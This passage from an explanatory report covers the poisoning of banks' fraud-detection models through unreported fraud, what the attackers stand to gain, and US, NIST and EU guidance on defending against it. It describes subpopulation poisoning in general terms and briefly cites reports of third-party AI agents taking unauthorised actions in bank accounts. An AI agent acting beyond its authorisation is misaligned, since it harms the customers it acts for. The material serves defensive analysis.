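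The comparison changes if the thief has many accounts. Eight quick attempts in eight weeks, each on a new account, would bring in an expected €7,200. Patience makes most sense when accounts are scarce and victims rarely check their statements. Poisoning a shared model also has a drawback for the gang, because other criminals can use the same weakness.

Evidence about real attackers suggests that they try simple methods first. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 pages that a commercial phishing detector had rated as uncertain. They identified 100 attempts to fool the detector, in which attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images, without any mathematical optimisation.

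Attackers have more reason to poison a model when evading it is difficult. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky, writing on Securelist, considered poisoning far more dangerous than evasion for one of their anti-spam models, because outsiders can't interact with that model directly. A fraudster can interact with a bank's model by trying to make a payment, and so has less need to poison it.

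Deliberate poisoning could spread quickly if somebody found a profitable method, as cryptocurrency mining on Google's cloud servers did. Bursztein describes how criminals began mining there with stolen cards and hijacked accounts after the price of bitcoin rose in 2017, and how thousands of people watched online tutorials on the technique. The benefits of poisoning, however, would be much harder for a criminal to see.

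Unreported fraud contaminates the training data whether or not a gang intends it to, so a gang's intentions matter less to the bank's defences than how many of its payments go unreported.

### How automation changes the cost

In 2025 the identity-checking company AU10TIX described fraudsters who test slightly different versions of a synthetic identity on several platforms, then reuse the identities in coordinated campaigns when they find a weak point. Sumsub, another identity-checking company, reported that fraud with synthetic identity documents in North America was more than 300% higher in the first quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. Both companies sell protection against this kind of fraud, and a large percentage increase can start from a small base.

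Automation makes a slow campaign easier to run. Software can manage hundreds of accounts at once, so waiting for weeks takes little of a criminal's time, and it can also make accounts cheaper to open. But cheaper accounts make quick theft more attractive too, since losing one matters less. Automation could therefore favour either strategy, depending on whether accounts or labour had been the main obstacle.

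Automating the attack doesn't shorten the wait for the next retraining or stop victims from complaining. Software that repeats the same routine on many accounts may also leave shared traces that help a bank link them.

Fraudulent automated payments could also become harder to recognise if they come from the customer's own software. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* mentions US lawmakers' concern about reports that third-party AI agents, programs that act on a customer's behalf, had taken unauthorised actions in bank accounts. These reports and the 2025 figures make a slow attack look more feasible, but they don't concern campaigns that lasted through several retrainings, so they don't show that anyone has carried one out.

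### US guidance on models

On 17 April 2026, US banking regulators replaced their main guidance on models, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve issued the new *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. The guidance is advisory, and the agencies write that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or adopt unsafe or unsound practices.

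The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It applies to statistical models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, which would include a typical fraud-detection model. It doesn't apply to simple fixed rules, such as blocking every transfer above a certain amount.

The agencies recommend that developers critically assess the quality and relevance of training data. They also recommend monitoring a model by comparing its outputs with real outcomes and checking whether changes in products, clients or data have made it less reliable. A bank could do all this and still miss gradual poisoning if the frauds go unreported.

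Two other recommendations are more useful against poisoning. The agencies suggest comparing a model with other models when its theory is hard to assess, and a frozen copy of the model could be used for this comparison. They also advise banks to consider the combined risk from models that rely on the same data, and poisoned data could contaminate all of them.

Under the guidance, a bank should generally validate a model, or check that it works as expected, before first using it. The timing of later validations depends partly on how often and how much the model changes. A bank that retrains monthly therefore has to decide for itself whether each new version needs a full validation. In urgent cases, it may use a model before validation is complete, with safeguards such as limits on its use or closer monitoring.

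Many banks buy their fraud-detection models, and the seller may not reveal the code or the training data. The agencies still recommend that banks validate and monitor these models. According to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*, a separate proposal on outside suppliers would let banks accept some remaining risk where reducing it is impractical. That guidance too would be non-binding, and comments on the proposal are due by 16 November 2026.

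Bank examiners can ask about AI without new rules. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, from June 2026, cites unnamed sources who said examiners were asking about suppliers, human oversight, contingency plans and "kill switches". The sources said the examiners were gathering information and had not restricted any specific uses.

Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have a new set of questions for inspecting AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the federal agencies also planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, though such a request imposes no duties on banks.

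### NIST's advice on poisoning

NIST's 2025 guide, which is voluntary, is the most detailed of these official texts on poisoning. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities. Gradual payment fraud fits between two of its categories: label-flipping attacks, in which the attacker chooses wrong labels, and clean-label attacks, in which the attacker has no control over labels. A fraudster can't assign labels but can choose payments that are likely to stay mislabeled.

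Subpopulation poisoning, which changes a model's decisions for a group of similar examples, most closely matches the fraudster's goal. The attack needs few poisoned examples, and the number scales with the size of the group. This suggests that a gang could affect the model's decisions on one narrow kind of payment while supplying a negligible share of all payments.

NIST says that poisoning which damages a whole model usually shows up in ordinary performance measures. It calls narrower attacks notoriously hard to defend against and cites a mathematical result on the limits of any defence against subpopulation poisoning. To reduce the risk, it suggests restricting access to the training data, cleaning the data, and keeping records that prove where the data came from and that nobody has altered it.

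Access restrictions and proof of origin protect against an insider who edits the records. They do little against a fraudulent transaction that was accepted as legitimate, because its record is authentic and only the label is wrong.

NIST also describes poison forensics, which traces a model's mistake back to the training examples that caused it. A bank could use this after discovering one fraud, if it had kept the data from the relevant retraining.

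### Binding duties in the European Union

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, payment institutions and other financial firms since January 2025. Unlike the US guidance, it is law, and it requires firms to protect the integrity of their data, watch their systems for unusual activity, and test and approve changes to those systems in a controlled way. They must also report major incidents involving their computer systems to the authorities.

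DORA has no specific rule on retraining or poisoned training data, so a bank has to work out how its general duties apply. Releasing a retrained model is plausibly a system change that needs testing and approval. Gradual poisoning is less clearly a reportable incident, because the fraudster may only have submitted payments to the bank's systems. Even if the bank reported it, the report would go to the authorities and might never become public.

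The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to poison the training data. If a system keeps learning after release, they must also reduce the risk that its own biased outputs will distort what it learns next. A fraud-detection model that trains on the payments it accepted faces both risks.

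The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems generally don't apply to fraud-detection models. The Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but makes an exception for those that detect financial fraud. A bank that also used its fraud scores to decide who gets a loan could lose that exception.
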